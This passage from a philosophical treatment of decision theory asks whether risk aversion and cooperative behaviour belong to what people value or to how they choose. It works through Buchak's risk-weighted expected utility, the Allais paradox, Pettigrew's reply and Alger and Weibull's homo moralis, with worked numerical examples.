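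## Attitudes to risk: part of what we value or part of how we choose

Most people would rather have 50 dollars than a coin toss for 100 dollars or nothing. The toss pays 50 dollars on average, so they have some aversion to risk, but their preference doesn't show whether that aversion is part of what they value or part of how they choose. Expected utility theory is the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion among four major challenges to the claim that the theory covers all rational preferences.

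The orthodox account puts caution among the values. If someone who maximises expected utility prefers the 50 dollars, then

u(50) − u(0) > u(100) − u(50),

so the first 50 dollars add more utility than the second 50. On a graph her utility function flattens as the sums grow. In this theory, being averse to risks with money and valuing each further dollar less than the one before are the same thing.

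Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, describes two people who turn down the toss for different reasons. Alice needs exactly 50 dollars for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second 50 dollars as much as the first, but he would rather be sure of getting something than risk getting nothing. The orthodox theorist must give both a utility function that flattens. This is wrong about Bob if utility measures how much people want things. The theorist can avoid the error by treating utility as only a summary of preferences, but then value and choice are not fully separable in concept, as with the walker's score of 7 for her comfortable stroll.

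On the orthodox account, people can also count as risk averse when they are not being cautious. Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *What is Risk Aversion?*, retell Bengt Hansson's story of a professional gambler who owns one copy of a book he loves. He refuses to swap it for an even chance of three copies or none. A decision analyst tells him he is risk averse, and he replies that this is nonsense, because a second and third copy would be almost worthless to him.

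### A separate function for risk

Buchak's alternative is risk-weighted expected utility, which adds a risk function, *r*, to the usual probabilities and utilities. For a gamble that yields the better of two outcomes with probability *p*, the score is

REU = u(low) + *r*(*p*) × (u(high) − u(low))

The agent counts the worse outcome in full and then adds the possible improvement over it, weighted by *r*(*p*) instead of by *p* itself. The function starts at *r*(0) = 0, ends at *r*(1) = 1 and never falls in between. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. (Writers on correlated choices use the letter *r* for a correlation, which has nothing to do with this function.)

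Someone with *r*(*p*) = *p*² gives an even chance of improvement a weight of only 1/4. Someone whose *r*(*p*) is 0 for every *p* below 1 ignores all improvements that are not certain, like the walker who judges each act by its worst outcome. With more than two outcomes, the agent starts with the value of the worst one and adds the gain from each outcome to the next better one, weighted by *r*(*p*), where *p* is her chance of doing at least that well. Suppose a gamble pays 1 dollar with probability 1/2, 2 dollars with probability 1/4 and 4 dollars with probability 1/4. If she values money linearly and her risk function is *p*², the gamble's score is 1 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/16 × 2 = 1.375, compared with an average payout of 2.

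Suppose Alice now has a smoother utility function, the square root of the money, and maximises ordinary expected utility. Bob values money linearly and has the risk function *p*². For Alice, a gamble that pays 100 dollars with probability *p* and otherwise nothing has an expected utility of 10*p*, which is the utility of 100*p*² dollars. Bob also values the gamble at 100*p*² dollars. Both would therefore value the even gamble at 25 dollars, and an observer who offered them only gambles of this kind could never tell them apart.

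Alice and Bob disagree about an even gamble between 100 and 200 dollars. Alice's score is (10 + 14.14)/2 = 12.07, the utility of about 146 dollars. Bob values the gamble at 100 + 1/4 × 100 = 125 dollars. Alice's caution fades as the sums grow because her utility curve gets straighter, whereas Bob wants the same discount as before. An observer who knows that each person fits one of these two descriptions can therefore use their choices to tell values from risk attitudes. But an observer who allows utility curves of any shape can still explain Bob's choices by his values. Suppose 0, 25, 100, 125 and 200 dollars have utilities of 0, 3, 6, 7 and 8. Then 25 dollars is worth exactly as much as the first gamble, between 0 and 100 dollars, and 125 dollars exactly as much as the second. Like Alice's curve, this one never gets steeper.

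However, bending the curve has implausible consequences. Suppose a person's utility curve never steepens and, however rich she is, she turns down an even chance of losing 100 dollars or gaining 110. Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that she must also turn down an even chance of losing 1,000 dollars or gaining any sum at all. Her first refusal implies that the value of a further dollar falls by at least one eleventh with every 210 dollars she acquires. These falls compound, so even an unlimited gain has only a limited value for her. Hardly anyone would refuse every such gamble. Bob turns down the small gamble, since −100 + 1/4 × 210 is negative, but he accepts a possible loss of 1,000 dollars as soon as the possible gain exceeds 3,000.

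### The Allais choices

Rabin's argument relies on someone refusing a bet at every level of wealth. In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais published an argument that needs only two choices, one between L1 and L2 and the other between L3 and L4.

| Gamble | Chance of nothing | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 90% | 0 | 10% |
| L2 | 89% | 11% | 0 |
| L3 | 1% | 89% | 10% |
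| L4 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

Most people choose L1 over L2, because the chances of winning are nearly equal and the prize in L1 is much larger. They also choose L4 over L3, because L4 makes them millionaires for certain, while L3 might leave them with nothing.

No utilities for the three sums fit both choices. If L1 has the higher expected utility, then 0.1 × u(5m) + 0.9 × u(0) is greater than 0.11 × u(1m) + 0.89 × u(0). Subtracting 0.89 × u(0) from both sides leaves

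0.1 × u(5m) + 0.01 × u(0) > 0.11 × u(1m).

If L4 has a higher expected utility than L3, then u(1m) is greater than 0.89 × u(1m) + 0.1 × u(5m) + 0.01 × u(0). Subtracting 0.89 × u(1m) from both sides shows that 0.11 × u(1m) is greater than 0.1 × u(5m) + 0.01 × u(0), which is the reverse of the earlier inequality. In both choices, the person can exchange an 11% chance of a million for a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. The choices differ only in what she gets the other 89% of the time, and this cancels out when she calculates expected utility.

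It doesn't cancel out in Buchak's formula. Suppose the three sums have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and the risk function is *p*². L1 then scores 0.02 and L2 scores 0.0121, while L3 scores 0.9901 and L4 scores 1, so L1 ranks above L2 and L4 above L3, as in the usual pattern. Raising the chance of a prize from 10% to 11% increases its weight by 0.0021, but raising it from 99% to 100% increases its weight by 0.0199.

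The orthodox theorist can reply that the outcomes are described incompletely, because leaving with nothing feels worse after passing up a certain million. On the same utilities, L4 would beat L3 only if that outcome had a utility below −9, so the disappointment would have to be more than nine times as bad as a million dollars is good. It could be milder for someone who thinks five million is hardly better than one. Broome would let the theorist include the disappointment in the outcome only if it is reasonable to mind it, but Schwarz objects that people can also have irrational preferences between outcomes. Someone who expects no disappointment may still choose L4 because she thinks certainty is the better way to get rich.

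Buchak's theory has its own awkward implications. Bob is indifferent between 25 dollars and an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing. If a fair coin toss determines which of the two he gets, he faces a 1/4 chance of nothing, a 1/2 chance of 25 dollars and a 1/4 chance of 100. He values this at 9/16 × 25 + 1/16 × 75 = 18.75 dollars, so he would pay up to 6.25 dollars to avoid a coin toss between two options he likes equally. This violates a principle called Betweenness, which *Rational risk‐aversion* defends as a compelling requirement of rationality. The paper recommends a rival theory, weighted-linear utility, which also allows people to treat risks differently when the stakes are millions of dollars rather than small change.

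### Whether caution is a desire

Buchak holds that a risk function represents how someone judges the means to their ends, rather than a belief or a desire. Bob wants money, and he thinks that securing a moderate sum serves this aim better than making a large sum merely possible. He doesn't believe that coins are likely to land against him, and he has no extra wish for a quiet life. A bolder friend could want money just as much and share all his beliefs, yet judge the means differently. On this account, caution belongs to the theory of choice, and people can rationally have different risk functions, just as they can have different utilities.

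Stefánsson and Bradley find this hard to accept. Buchak describes desires as attitudes that we try to make the world fit, and Bob does try to make the world fit his caution, by refusing bets and hedging the risks he already runs. They conclude that his attitude to risk is a desire about how chances are distributed, not about any sum of money.

They work this out in the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey, who assigned a desirability, V, to any proposition. If *A* and *B* cannot both be true, Jeffrey's rule is

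V(*A* or *B*) = [P(*A*) × V(*A*) + P(*B*) × V(*B*)] / P(*A* or *B*)

Stefánsson and Bradley add propositions about objective chances, such as "the chance of winning 100 dollars is one half". The orthodox theory requires this proposition to be half as desirable as winning for certain, but Jeffrey's rule does not. They trace the requirement to what they call Chance Neutrality, the principle that a person who knows whether an outcome has happened should not care what chance it had. They reject this as a condition of rationality because it limits what a person may care about, and they think rationality concerns only how her attitudes fit together.

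In this framework, Alice values each extra dollar less the more money she has, while Bob values each increase in his chance of getting money more as that chance approaches certainty. The same person can also be bold with her savings and timid about her health, because she has a separate attitude to the chances of each good. Buchak, by contrast, gives each agent one risk function for all goods.

The framework also covers a preference that Buchak's theory cannot explain. Suppose you know that one coin is fair and that another has either two heads or two tails. A bet on either coin pays 10 dollars if it lands heads. Many people will pay more for the bet on the fair coin, although they think heads equally likely on both. Buchak's formula gives both bets the same score, *r*(1/2) × u(10), if winning nothing has utility 0. For Stefánsson and Bradley, the bet on the fair coin certainly gives you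 a half chance of winning, while the other bet gives you either a full chance or none. Someone who finds a half chance more than half as desirable as a full one will prefer the fair coin.

This seems to require the opposite of Bob's attitude, since he finds a half chance of a prize less than half as desirable as the prize. But people can be cautious in both ways if each extra dollar also matters less to them the more they have. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that the median person valued a half chance of 100 dollars at 36 dollars. If her utility for money is its square root, 36 dollars is 60% as desirable as 100 dollars, and so is the half chance. She then turns down fair gambles and still prefers the fair coin.

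In his textbook chapter *Risk*, Schwarz uses Jeffrey's rule to defend expected utility. He points out that choosing an act amounts to choosing that one or another of its possible outcomes will happen. If the desirability of getting one or another outcome is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by probability, then the desirability of the act is its expected utility. On this argument, expected utility follows from how desirability works, so decision theory and axiology would not be normatively independent. Stefánsson and Bradley can accept the averaging and still permit caution, because they count chances among the things a person desires. Buchak has to deny that the value of an uncertain act is an average of this kind.

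Stefánsson and Bradley treat caution as part of what a person values rather than part of how she chooses, but they still keep the theories of value and choice separate. Someone can say that she wants her chances spread evenly without saying anything about how to choose. Their argument from the way Bob arranges his affairs is not decisive, though. People try to bring about whatever they prefer, including things they want only as means. An expected utility maximiser also tries to get the best bets, and we don't infer that she desires bets for their own sake. A better test would be to ask Bob, after he has won 100 dollars in a lottery, whether he wishes that the win had been certain all along. If he doesn't care, his caution looks more like a view about means.

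### Pettigrew's defence of expected utility

Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. He gave a shorter version of the argument in *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014). He assigns utilities to pairs of an outcome and an act, so that 100 dollars won on a coin toss differs from 100 dollars received for certain. The utility of a pair is the utility of the outcome when certain, multiplied by the weight Buchak's formula gives the outcome in that gamble and divided by the outcome's probability. For Bob, the 100 dollars in the toss have a weight of 1/4 and a probability of 1/2, so their utility is 100 × (1/4) ÷ (1/2) = 50. The other outcome is still worth 0, so the expected utility of the toss is 1/2 × 50 = 25, as on Buchak's theory.

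Pettigrew limits redescription by tying the utility of each pair of an outcome and an act to the utility of getting that outcome for certain, so his theory avoids Broome's charge of emptiness. If someone's preferences satisfy Buchak's conditions, they determine the person's probabilities and utilities as precisely on Pettigrew's theory as on Buchak's.

Buchak objects that decision theory is about taking means to ends, and that pairing an outcome with an act mixes means with ends. Pettigrew replies with a case from Bernard Williams. It is neither irrational nor immoral for me to think a prisoner's death worse if I kill him than if a firing squad does. If I may adjust the badness of the death for my part in it, Pettigrew sees no reason why Bob may not adjust the value of 100 dollars for the riskiness of the act.

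Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, grants that Pettigrew has solved the problem of consistency, but finds another fault, which Bob's even gamble between 100 and 200 dollars illustrates. The lower prize has a weight of 3/4 and a probability of 1/2, so its new utility is 1.5 × 100 = 150. The higher prize's new utility is 0.5 × 200 = 100. The average is 125, as it should be, but Bob now appears to prefer winning 100 dollars in this gamble to winning 200. If we subtract 100 from all his original utilities, which only moves the zero point, the new utilities become 0 and 50, and the higher prize has the higher utility again. A ranking that depends on an arbitrary zero point can't show what Bob likes, and Buchak calls the redescribed utility a muddle of two attitudes.

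Each of the three functions in Buchak's theory corresponds to something recognisable in a person's preferences. The person's probabilities are reflected in the events they would rather bet on. Their utilities are reflected in which changes of prize compensate for each other between gambles that rank the events in the same order, and their risk function in how much an improvement in the best event counts. This supports separability in evidence, as long as the observer keeps the outcomes fixed. That condition is important because, as Pettigrew shows, the same preferences fit either Buchak's theory or expected utility theory once the outcomes can include the act.

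Pettigrew also argues that the value a person puts on an act should be a good estimate of how valuable it will turn out to be. Suppose one bet pays 100 if a coin lands heads, another pays 100 if it lands tails, and a third option pays 50 for certain. An expected utility maximiser values each option at 50. Bob values the bets at 25 each and the certain sum at 50. If the coin lands heads, the true values are 100, 0 and 50. The squared errors add up to 2,500 + 2,500 = 5,000 for the expected utility maximiser and 5,625 + 625 = 6,250 for Bob. The totals are the same if the coin lands tails, so Bob's estimates are less accurate either way.

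Buchak answers that the value of an act is a judgement of how well it serves the agent's aims compared with other acts, not a forecast. Bob would also reject the way Pettigrew adds up errors, since he thinks it more important to be right about bad results than about good ones. The result also depends on squaring the errors, because the plain errors add up to 100 for both people. Bob doesn't choose badly in this example either, since he takes the certain 50, which neither bet is sure to beat. Pettigrew's argument is persuasive only for someone who already thinks that errors in good and bad cases should count equally, and this is very close to what he and Buchak disagree about. Buchak concedes, however, that her theory can't portray people as simply trying to estimate the value of their acts accurately.

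### Caution about goodness itself

Broome applies the axioms of expected utility to goodness rather than to what one person wants. He treats them as conditions on which prospects are better than others. If betterness satisfies the axioms, some utility function represents it, so one prospect is better than another exactly when its expected utility is higher. But it doesn't follow that this utility measures how good the outcomes are.

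Suppose that one treatment will certainly give a patient a life worth 36, and another gives him an even chance of a life worth 100 or a life worth 0. The axioms allow either treatment to be better. If betterness goes by expected goodness, the second is better, because its expected goodness is 50. If the utility that represents betterness is instead the square root of goodness, the first is better, because its expected utility is 6 and the second's is 5.

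Bernoulli's hypothesis, which Broome named after the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, is the claim that equal increases in goodness always bring equal increases in utility. If it is true, the better prospect is always the one with more expected goodness, and it is a mistake to be cautious about goodness. Broome's defence starts from the suggestion that calling one improvement twice as great as another may just mean that it counts for twice as much when we weigh risks. On that view, if the certain treatment really is better, we were wrong to call the life it offers worth only 36 when the best life is worth 100.

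*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2019) distinguishes two views about maximising expected value that are often confused. On the primitive view, ethics or some other source fixes how good each outcome is without reference to risk, and it is a further claim that people should maximise the expectation of those values. On the axiomatic view, the values merely represent a consistent ranking of prospects.

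The distinction exposes a weakness in the slogan "maximise expected goodness". Its defenders often rely on the axioms, but these only require a ranking of prospects to be consistent and don't mention amounts of goodness. If goodness has an independent measure, the axioms permit a ranking that is cautious about it, such as the one that uses the square root. If goodness has no such measure, there are no amounts to average. So the axioms don't support Bernoulli's hypothesis unless we make it true by definition, and then we need a theory of risk to say how much better one outcome is than another. On the primitive view, the two theories remain separable in concept, but neutrality about risk needs a separate argument.

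Tarsney notes that the standard argument for the primitive view relies on the long run. Over an endless series of independent gambles, maximising expected value is almost certain to outperform any given alternative. This argument is reasonable for an insurer, but less so for the patient, who has only one life. The hypothesis also matters for John Harsanyi's theorem about several people's interests, because the utilities added up in the theorem measure how well off people are only if some version of the hypothesis holds.

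### How the parts constrain one another

A complete decision theory needs a scoring rule, a supposition rule and a rule about whether to keep to a plan after learning more, and each answers a different question. Newcomb's problem shows that changing either of the first two can change the choice while the other stays fixed. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes whatever her risk function, because doing so pays 1,000 dollars more regardless of what the opaque box contains. An evidential or functional decision theorist with the risk function *p*² scores taking one box at 0.99² × 1,000,000 = 980,100 and taking both at 1,000 + 0.01² × 1,000,000 = 1,100, so she takes one. If she considers only the worst outcome of each option, she compares 0 with 1,000 and takes both.

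The answers still limit one another once we require the agent to behave sensibly over time. The person with utilities of 0, 1 and 2 and the risk function *p*² chooses L4 over L3. Suppose a draw from 100 tickets decides the prizes. L3 pays nothing on ticket 1, five million on tickets 2 to 11 and one million on the rest, while L4 pays one million on every ticket. Before she chooses, a friend offers to tell her whether the ticket number is above 11. If it is, both gambles pay one million. If it isn't, she would prefer L3, because its 10/11 chance of five million scores (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65, against 1 for L4. If she foresees this, she can see that accepting the offer amounts to choosing L3, which scores 0.9901 before she learns anything, while choosing L4 without the information scores 1. She therefore asks her friend not to tell her.

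This doesn't happen with ordinary expected utility, because a plan's score today is the average of the scores it will have after she learns more. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an expected utility maximiser never has a reason to refuse free information, provided, among other conditions, that she still has all her options afterwards. The supposition rule also matters, because an evidential decision theorist with ordinary expected utility would refuse to look into Newcomb's opaque box before choosing. She knows that she would take both boxes after looking, and taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty.

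Peter Hammond proved in 1988 that a person must rank her options by expected utility at each stage of a decision tree if she meets two conditions. Her preferences must be continuous, and she must treat every remaining choice the same way whether it stands alone or forms part of a larger tree. Those who reject expected utility therefore have to reject the second condition or explain why it applies only sometimes.

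Rachael Briggs developed the objection to Buchak by adding a small bonus for hearing the information. In the ticket example, the person could take the bonus, hear the news and still choose L4, which is better than L4 alone whatever the ticket. But if she expects to switch to L3 after hearing the news, she refuses the bonus. Buchak replies that the objection depends on what a person is. If she is a series of momentary selves who can't bind each other, no self can choose the better sequence, and the result is like a game in which two players both do their best and both end up worse off. If she is one agent who acts over time, she can be resolute, which means making the best plan in advance and carrying it out. She then takes the bonus and keeps to L4. So we can't judge whether a cautious scoring rule is coherent without knowing how the agent plans.

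Brian Weatherson argues directly from a principle about planning to a conclusion about the risk function. His single-choice principle applies to problems in which the agent makes only one real choice. On this principle, if it is rational to decide beforehand to do *X* should the choice arise, then it must also be rational to do *X* when the choice does arise. The reasoning is that "what should I do if this happens?" and "this has happened, so what should I do?" are the same question.

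Some algebra shows why the principle is so demanding. Let the worst prize have utility 0 and the best utility 1, and suppose a person may have to choose between a certain prize worth *x* and a chance *s* of the best prize. When the choice arises, she is indifferent if *x* = *r*(*s*). Now suppose she decides in advance. The choice will arise with probability *q*, and she gets the worst prize if it doesn't. Planning to take the certain prize has value *r*(*q*) × *x*, and planning to gamble has value *r*(*qs*). The principle requires her to be indifferent here too when *x* = *r*(*s*), so *r*(*qs*) = *r*(*q*) × *r*(*s*). If *r* always rises with the probability, only powers such as *p*² or *p*³ satisfy this equation.

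Next, suppose she gets the best prize if the choice doesn't arise, and let *q* and *s* both be 1/2. Planning to take the certain prize now scores *x* + *r*(1/2) × (1 − *x*), and planning to gamble scores *r*(3/4). Since *x* = *r*(1/2), she is indifferent only if

*r*(3/4) = 2 × *r*(1/2) − *r*(1/2)².

For *p*², the left side is 0.5625 and the right side is 0.4375. The only positive power that makes the two sides equal is 1, so *r*(*p*) = *p* and the agent maximises expected utility.

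Resolute choosers reject the principle. They say that before the choice arises, the question is about a whole gamble, and part of the gamble's value lies in what would happen if the choice never arose. Once the choice arises, the question is about only the part that remains, so the answers may differ. Weatherson accepts that nobody can exploit a person merely because she violates his principle. He accuses her of inconsistency instead, but that objection applies only to people who think the two questions are the same. Resolute choosers still have to explain why possibilities that can no longer happen should affect what they do.

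If caution is part of how we choose, as Buchak holds, Weatherson's argument concerns only the theory of choice and leaves values and choice normatively independent. If caution is a desire about chances, the same argument would limit what people may want, and a follower of Hume would have to resist it. Stefánsson and Bradley could reply that the person faces different chances before and after the choice arises. Because they count chances among the things people value, the two decisions would have different outcomes, and the person could decide differently each time without being inconsistent.

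## Correlated choices: helping out of concern or out of reasoning

Like caution, a habit of helping other people can come from what a person values or from how she chooses. The donation game is the simplest game for comparing the two explanations. Two players each decide whether to help the other, without knowing what the other will do. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by *c* and raises the other player's by a larger amount, *b*. If both help, each gets *b* − *c*, and if neither does, each gets nothing. A selfish player who reasons causally never helps, because helping can only lower her own payoff.

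She may help if she cares about the other player. Her concern weight, *a*, is how much one unit of the other player's payoff counts in her utility, against one unit of her own. Helping costs her *c* and gives the other player *b*, which is worth *ab* to her, so she helps if

*ab* > *c*.

A selfish player may also help if she reasons evidentially. Suppose she and the other player tend to choose alike, perhaps because they grew up together. The correlation, *r*, is how much likelier the other player is to help if she helps than if she doesn't. If those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, *r* is 0.6. When *b* is 5 and *c* is 2, helping has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 5 − 2 = 2, and not helping has 0.2 × 5 = 1. In general, helping raises her expected receipts by *rb*, so she helps if

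*rb* > *c*.

The economists Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, describe a player who reasons causally and gives no weight to the other player's payoff, but may help anyway. They call her *homo moralis*. Her utility is

(1 − *k*) × own payoff + *k* × own payoff if both players acted as she does.

The weight *k*, which runs from 0 to 1, is her degree of morality. At 0 she is simply selfish. At 1 she is *homo kantiensis*, after Immanuel Kant's rule that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. If she helps, her own payoff falls by *c*, while the payoff she would get if both players acted alike rises from 0 to *b* − *c*. Her utility therefore changes by −(1 − *k*)*c* + *k*(*b* − *c*), which equals *kb* − *c*, and she helps if

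*kb* > *c*.

With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 2, each of these players helps if her weight or correlation exceeds 0.4. Biologists call the same inequality Hamilton's rule. William Hamilton showed in 1964 that natural selection can favour costly help between relatives if *Rb* > *c*, where *R* is their degree of relatedness, which is 1/2 for full siblings.

The conditions on *a*, *r* and *k* match because the donation game is a special case in which helping costs *c* and gives *b* whatever the other player does. The match therefore doesn't show that the three are the same quantity, or that there is no difference between caring about people and reasoning about them.

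### Correlation in evolution

Hamilton's rule resembles the evidential condition because of how biologists calculate fitness. When individuals pair up at random, a strategy's average fitness depends on how common each strategy is in the population, but when like tends to meet like, it depends on how often the strategy's users meet users of each strategy. Skyrms's *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994) argues that the right framework for the correlated case is that of Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, the classic statement of evidential decision theory. Where an evidential reasoner uses a conditional probability to measure how good or bad the news of an act would be, a biologist uses the proportion of cooperators who meet other cooperators.

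Skyrms (2002), in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and “The Logic of Decision”*, derived Hamilton's rule in this way. In a donation game, cooperators are fitter on average than defectors if

[P(partner cooperates | one cooperates) − P(partner cooperates | one defects)] × *b* > *c*.

The quantity in brackets is *r*, so relatedness enters the rule as a correlation. Biologists have often explained the rule in terms of concern instead. In 1971 Hamilton suggested a simple test that adds to each individual's payoff the partner's payoff multiplied by their relatedness. This gives the same utilities as a concern weight. In Hamilton's example, siblings get 2 each if they both defect and 3 each if they both cooperate, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 1. This is a donation game with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, plus 2 for everybody, so cooperation and defection come out equal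 whether relatedness is treated as a concern weight or as a correlation.

Skyrms then raised the lone defector's payoff from 4 to 7 and replaced the siblings with clones. Clones always meet their own type, so cooperators get 3, defectors get 2, and cooperation spreads. Hamilton's test adds the partner's whole payoff to the individual's own, because clones have a relatedness of 1. Two cooperators score 3 + 3 = 6 each, two defectors score 4 each, and both members of a mixed pair score 8. According to these scores, a rare defector would do better than the cooperators around it, and the population would settle on a mixture. This prediction is wrong because it relies on mixed pairs, which clones never form.

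Hamilton's full theory avoids the mistake. It takes an average cooperator's fitness, subtracts what she gains from other cooperators because of the correlation, and adds what she contributes to them. The two amounts are equal, because the average cooperator gives as much of this help as she receives. So a biologist gets the same result by counting either what cooperators receive or what they give. An individual deciding whether to help can't assume the two amounts are equal for her, because she may give help and receive none.

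A biologist who wants to know how fast a strategy will spread has to find out how its users fare on average. Causal decision theorists can do the same calculation, so Skyrms's result is not an argument for evidential decision theory. They would add that each cooperator could have kept *c* for herself without changing what her partner did. A functional decision theorist would ask where the correlation comes from. If siblings share a gene that makes them helpful without affecting how they reason, the gene resembles the lesion that makes people like smoking, and she would ignore the correlation.

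Alger and Weibull asked which preferences natural selection would favour if people acted on their preferences but reproduced according to their payoffs. In their model, people meet in pairs and can't see each other's preferences. The index of assortativity, σ, is how much likelier a member of the established population is to meet another member than a rare mutant is. Mutants therefore meet each other with probability σ when they are very rare, and their average payoff is

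(1 − σ) × payoff against an established member + σ × payoff against another mutant.

This is the utility of *homo moralis* with *k* equal to σ. If everyone already acts on that utility function, their strategy is the best one by this measure, so no mutant with a different strategy can do better.

For interactions between siblings, σ is 1/2. Alger and Weibull also imagine business students whose teachers change what they say about ethics. If classes have 100 students, a new lesson influences 40 of them, and half of all graduates go into business with a classmate, σ is about 0.2. The model predicts that the same person will be quite moral with her family and much more selfish in an anonymous market.

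The abstract of *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* reports a counterexample to Alger and Weibull's main theorem and a way to repair the theorem. It also reports that if equilibria can involve randomising, any stable preference leads to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism. So it is unsettled whether correlation in evolution produces Kantians or altruists. On either account, though, natural selection can give people who reason causally a value that leads them to choose as an evidential rule would.

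### Where the conditions come apart

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 2 if the other cooperates and by 1 if the other defects. It raises the other player's payoff by 3 in the first case and by 4 in the second, so there is no longer a single cost or benefit to put into the inequalities.

A causal reasoner with a concern weight of 0.6 defects against someone who is sure to cooperate, because cooperating is worth 3 + 0.6 × 3 = 4.8 to her and defecting is worth 5 + 0 = 5. She cooperates with someone who is sure to defect, because cooperating is then worth 0 + 0.6 × 5 = 3 and defecting is worth 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.6. Her choices differ because a defector gains 4 from her cooperation while she loses only 1, whereas a cooperator gains 3 while she loses 2.

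Now take a selfish evidential reasoner who faces a correlation of 0.6. Suppose the other player copies her act with probability 0.6 and otherwise cooperates at a fixed rate *s*. The expected payoffs are

cooperating: 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 3*s* = 1.8 + 1.2*s*

defecting: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (1 + 4*s*) = 1 + 1.6*s*.

Cooperating is better by 0.8 − 0.4*s*. Since *s* can't exceed 1, the difference is at least 0.4, so she cooperates whatever she thinks about the other player's habits. A concern weight of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.6 therefore lead to different choices when the other player is very likely to cooperate.

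The evidential reasoner is much closer to *homo moralis*. Her expected payoff is 0.6 times what she gets if the other player acts as she does, plus 0.4 times what she gets against someone who cooperates at rate *s*. For a choice between the two acts, this equals the utility of *homo moralis* with *k* = 0.6, facing a player who cooperates at rate *s*. The equality holds in any symmetric two-player game where the correlation comes from copying. But 0.6 is a probability for the evidential reasoner, whereas for *homo moralis* it measures what she wants.

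Counting how often people cooperate may not show whether they act out of concern or out of reasoning. Alger and Weibull let players randomise in an example that adds 2 to every payoff in this dilemma. A population of *homo moralis* always defects if *k* is 1/4 or less and always cooperates if *k* is 2/3 or more. In between, its members randomise, and when *k* is 0.6 they cooperate with probability 7/8. Players with a concern weight of 0.6 can settle at the same probability, because each prefers to cooperate when the other's chance of cooperating is below 7/8 and to defect when it is above 7/8.

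### Looking before choosing

A better test is to let the player see the other's move before she makes her own. In the donation game, this removes the selfish evidential reasoner's motive for helping because, as with the psychological twins, her choice is no longer evidence about the other player's. The concerned player still helps if *ab* > *c*, because the other player still benefits. *Homo moralis* still helps if *kb* > *c*, because she can still compare what would happen if both players acted as she does.

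The kinds of players respond differently to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each cell, the first number is the player's score for cooperating and the second is her score for defecting.

| Player | The other has cooperated | The other has defected |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned, *a* = 0.6 | 4.8 and 5, so she defects | 3 and 1.6, so she cooperates |
| *Homo moralis*, *k* = 0.6 | 3 and 2.6, so she cooperates | 1.8 and 1, so she cooperates |
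| Selfish and evidential | 3 and 5, so she defects | 0 and 1, so she defects |

(If *homo moralis* can randomise, she cooperates with a known cooperator only five times in six, but she still always cooperates with a known defector.)

These differences count against the claim that the distinction is empty. If "she cares about him" and "she thinks he will choose as she does" described the same fact, telling her what he had done could not remove one reason and leave the other. The test does not require a view about which motive is better or which decision theory is correct. The evidential explanation lets an observer predict that the evidential reasoner will stop helping once she learns what he chose. An observer who instead credits her with a taste for cooperating when she does not know his choice has to invent that taste after seeing what she did.

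The test assumes that she decides afresh when she gets the information. A selfish player who keeps to a plan she made before looking could go on helping, and an observer might mistake this for concern. A simpler check for concern is to change who benefits. If her help starts going to a stranger whose choices are uncorrelated with hers, she loses the evidential reason to help but keeps any general goodwill. This check would not work for *homo moralis* if her degree of morality, *k*, depends on whom she is dealing with, as Alger and Weibull predict, because *k* might fall along with the correlation.

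It is also less clear what *homo moralis* should do when the players have different roles. In one of Alger and Weibull's examples, a coin toss makes one of two people rich and the other poor, and the rich one may give the poor one money. A strategy is the amount a person would give if she were rich. *Homo kantiensis* gives half the difference in wealth, because this is the best strategy for everyone to have before the toss. With a lower *k*, the rich person weighs the poor one's gain by *k*, as someone with a concern weight of *k* would. We could treat the second mover in the Prisoner's Dilemma in the same way, by supposing that a coin decided who moved first. If *homo moralis* would have cooperated as first mover, her scores for cooperating and defecting against a cooperator are now in the ratio of 4.8 to 5, so she defects, like the concerned player. She therefore still has the Kantian motive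 after seeing the other player's move, but which action it favours depends on what counts as acting alike.

Kantians and altruists can still behave very differently. Alger and Weibull credit Ariel Rubinstein with an example in which two people each choose between A and B. If they choose the same letter, both get nothing. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 2 and the one who chose B gets 1. *Homo kantiensis* tosses a coin, because if everybody did so the average payoff would be 3/4, the best that any shared strategy can achieve. Suppose she visits a country where everyone chooses A. An altruist or a selfish visitor would choose B, and the local would get 2. *Homo kantiensis* still tosses her coin, so the local gets only 1 on average and would be better off meeting someone selfish.

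### Nozick's decision value

Nozick, who had introduced philosophers to Newcomb's problem, later came to think that nobody should rely wholly on either the causal or the evidential rule. In *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, Nozick (1991) varied the sum in the transparent box. People who normally take both boxes become reluctant when the transparent one holds a single dollar, and those who normally take only the opaque box hesitate to leave $900,000 behind. Yet if the predictor is right 99% of the time, the evidential rule favors leaving any sum below $980,000.

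He proposed that an agent should score each act by its decision value,

DV = *W*<sub>c</sub> × causal expected utility + *W*<sub>e</sub> × evidential expected utility.

The weights could express how confident she is in each rule, but Nozick preferred a stronger reading, in which both rules capture legitimate reasons and each deserves some weight even from someone who has no doubts.

If the weights add up to 1, she takes only the opaque box as long as the transparent one holds less than *W*<sub>e</sub> × 980,000 dollars. With equal weights, she switches to taking both once the transparent box holds more than 490,000 dollars. The formula explains why people waver. But some people take both boxes in the original problem and only the opaque box when the transparent one holds a dollar. To explain their choices, the formula must give the evidential rule an extreme weight, between about one in a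 million and one in a thousand. Nozick allows the weights to vary with the type of decision, which makes the formula easier to fit to people's choices and harder to refute.

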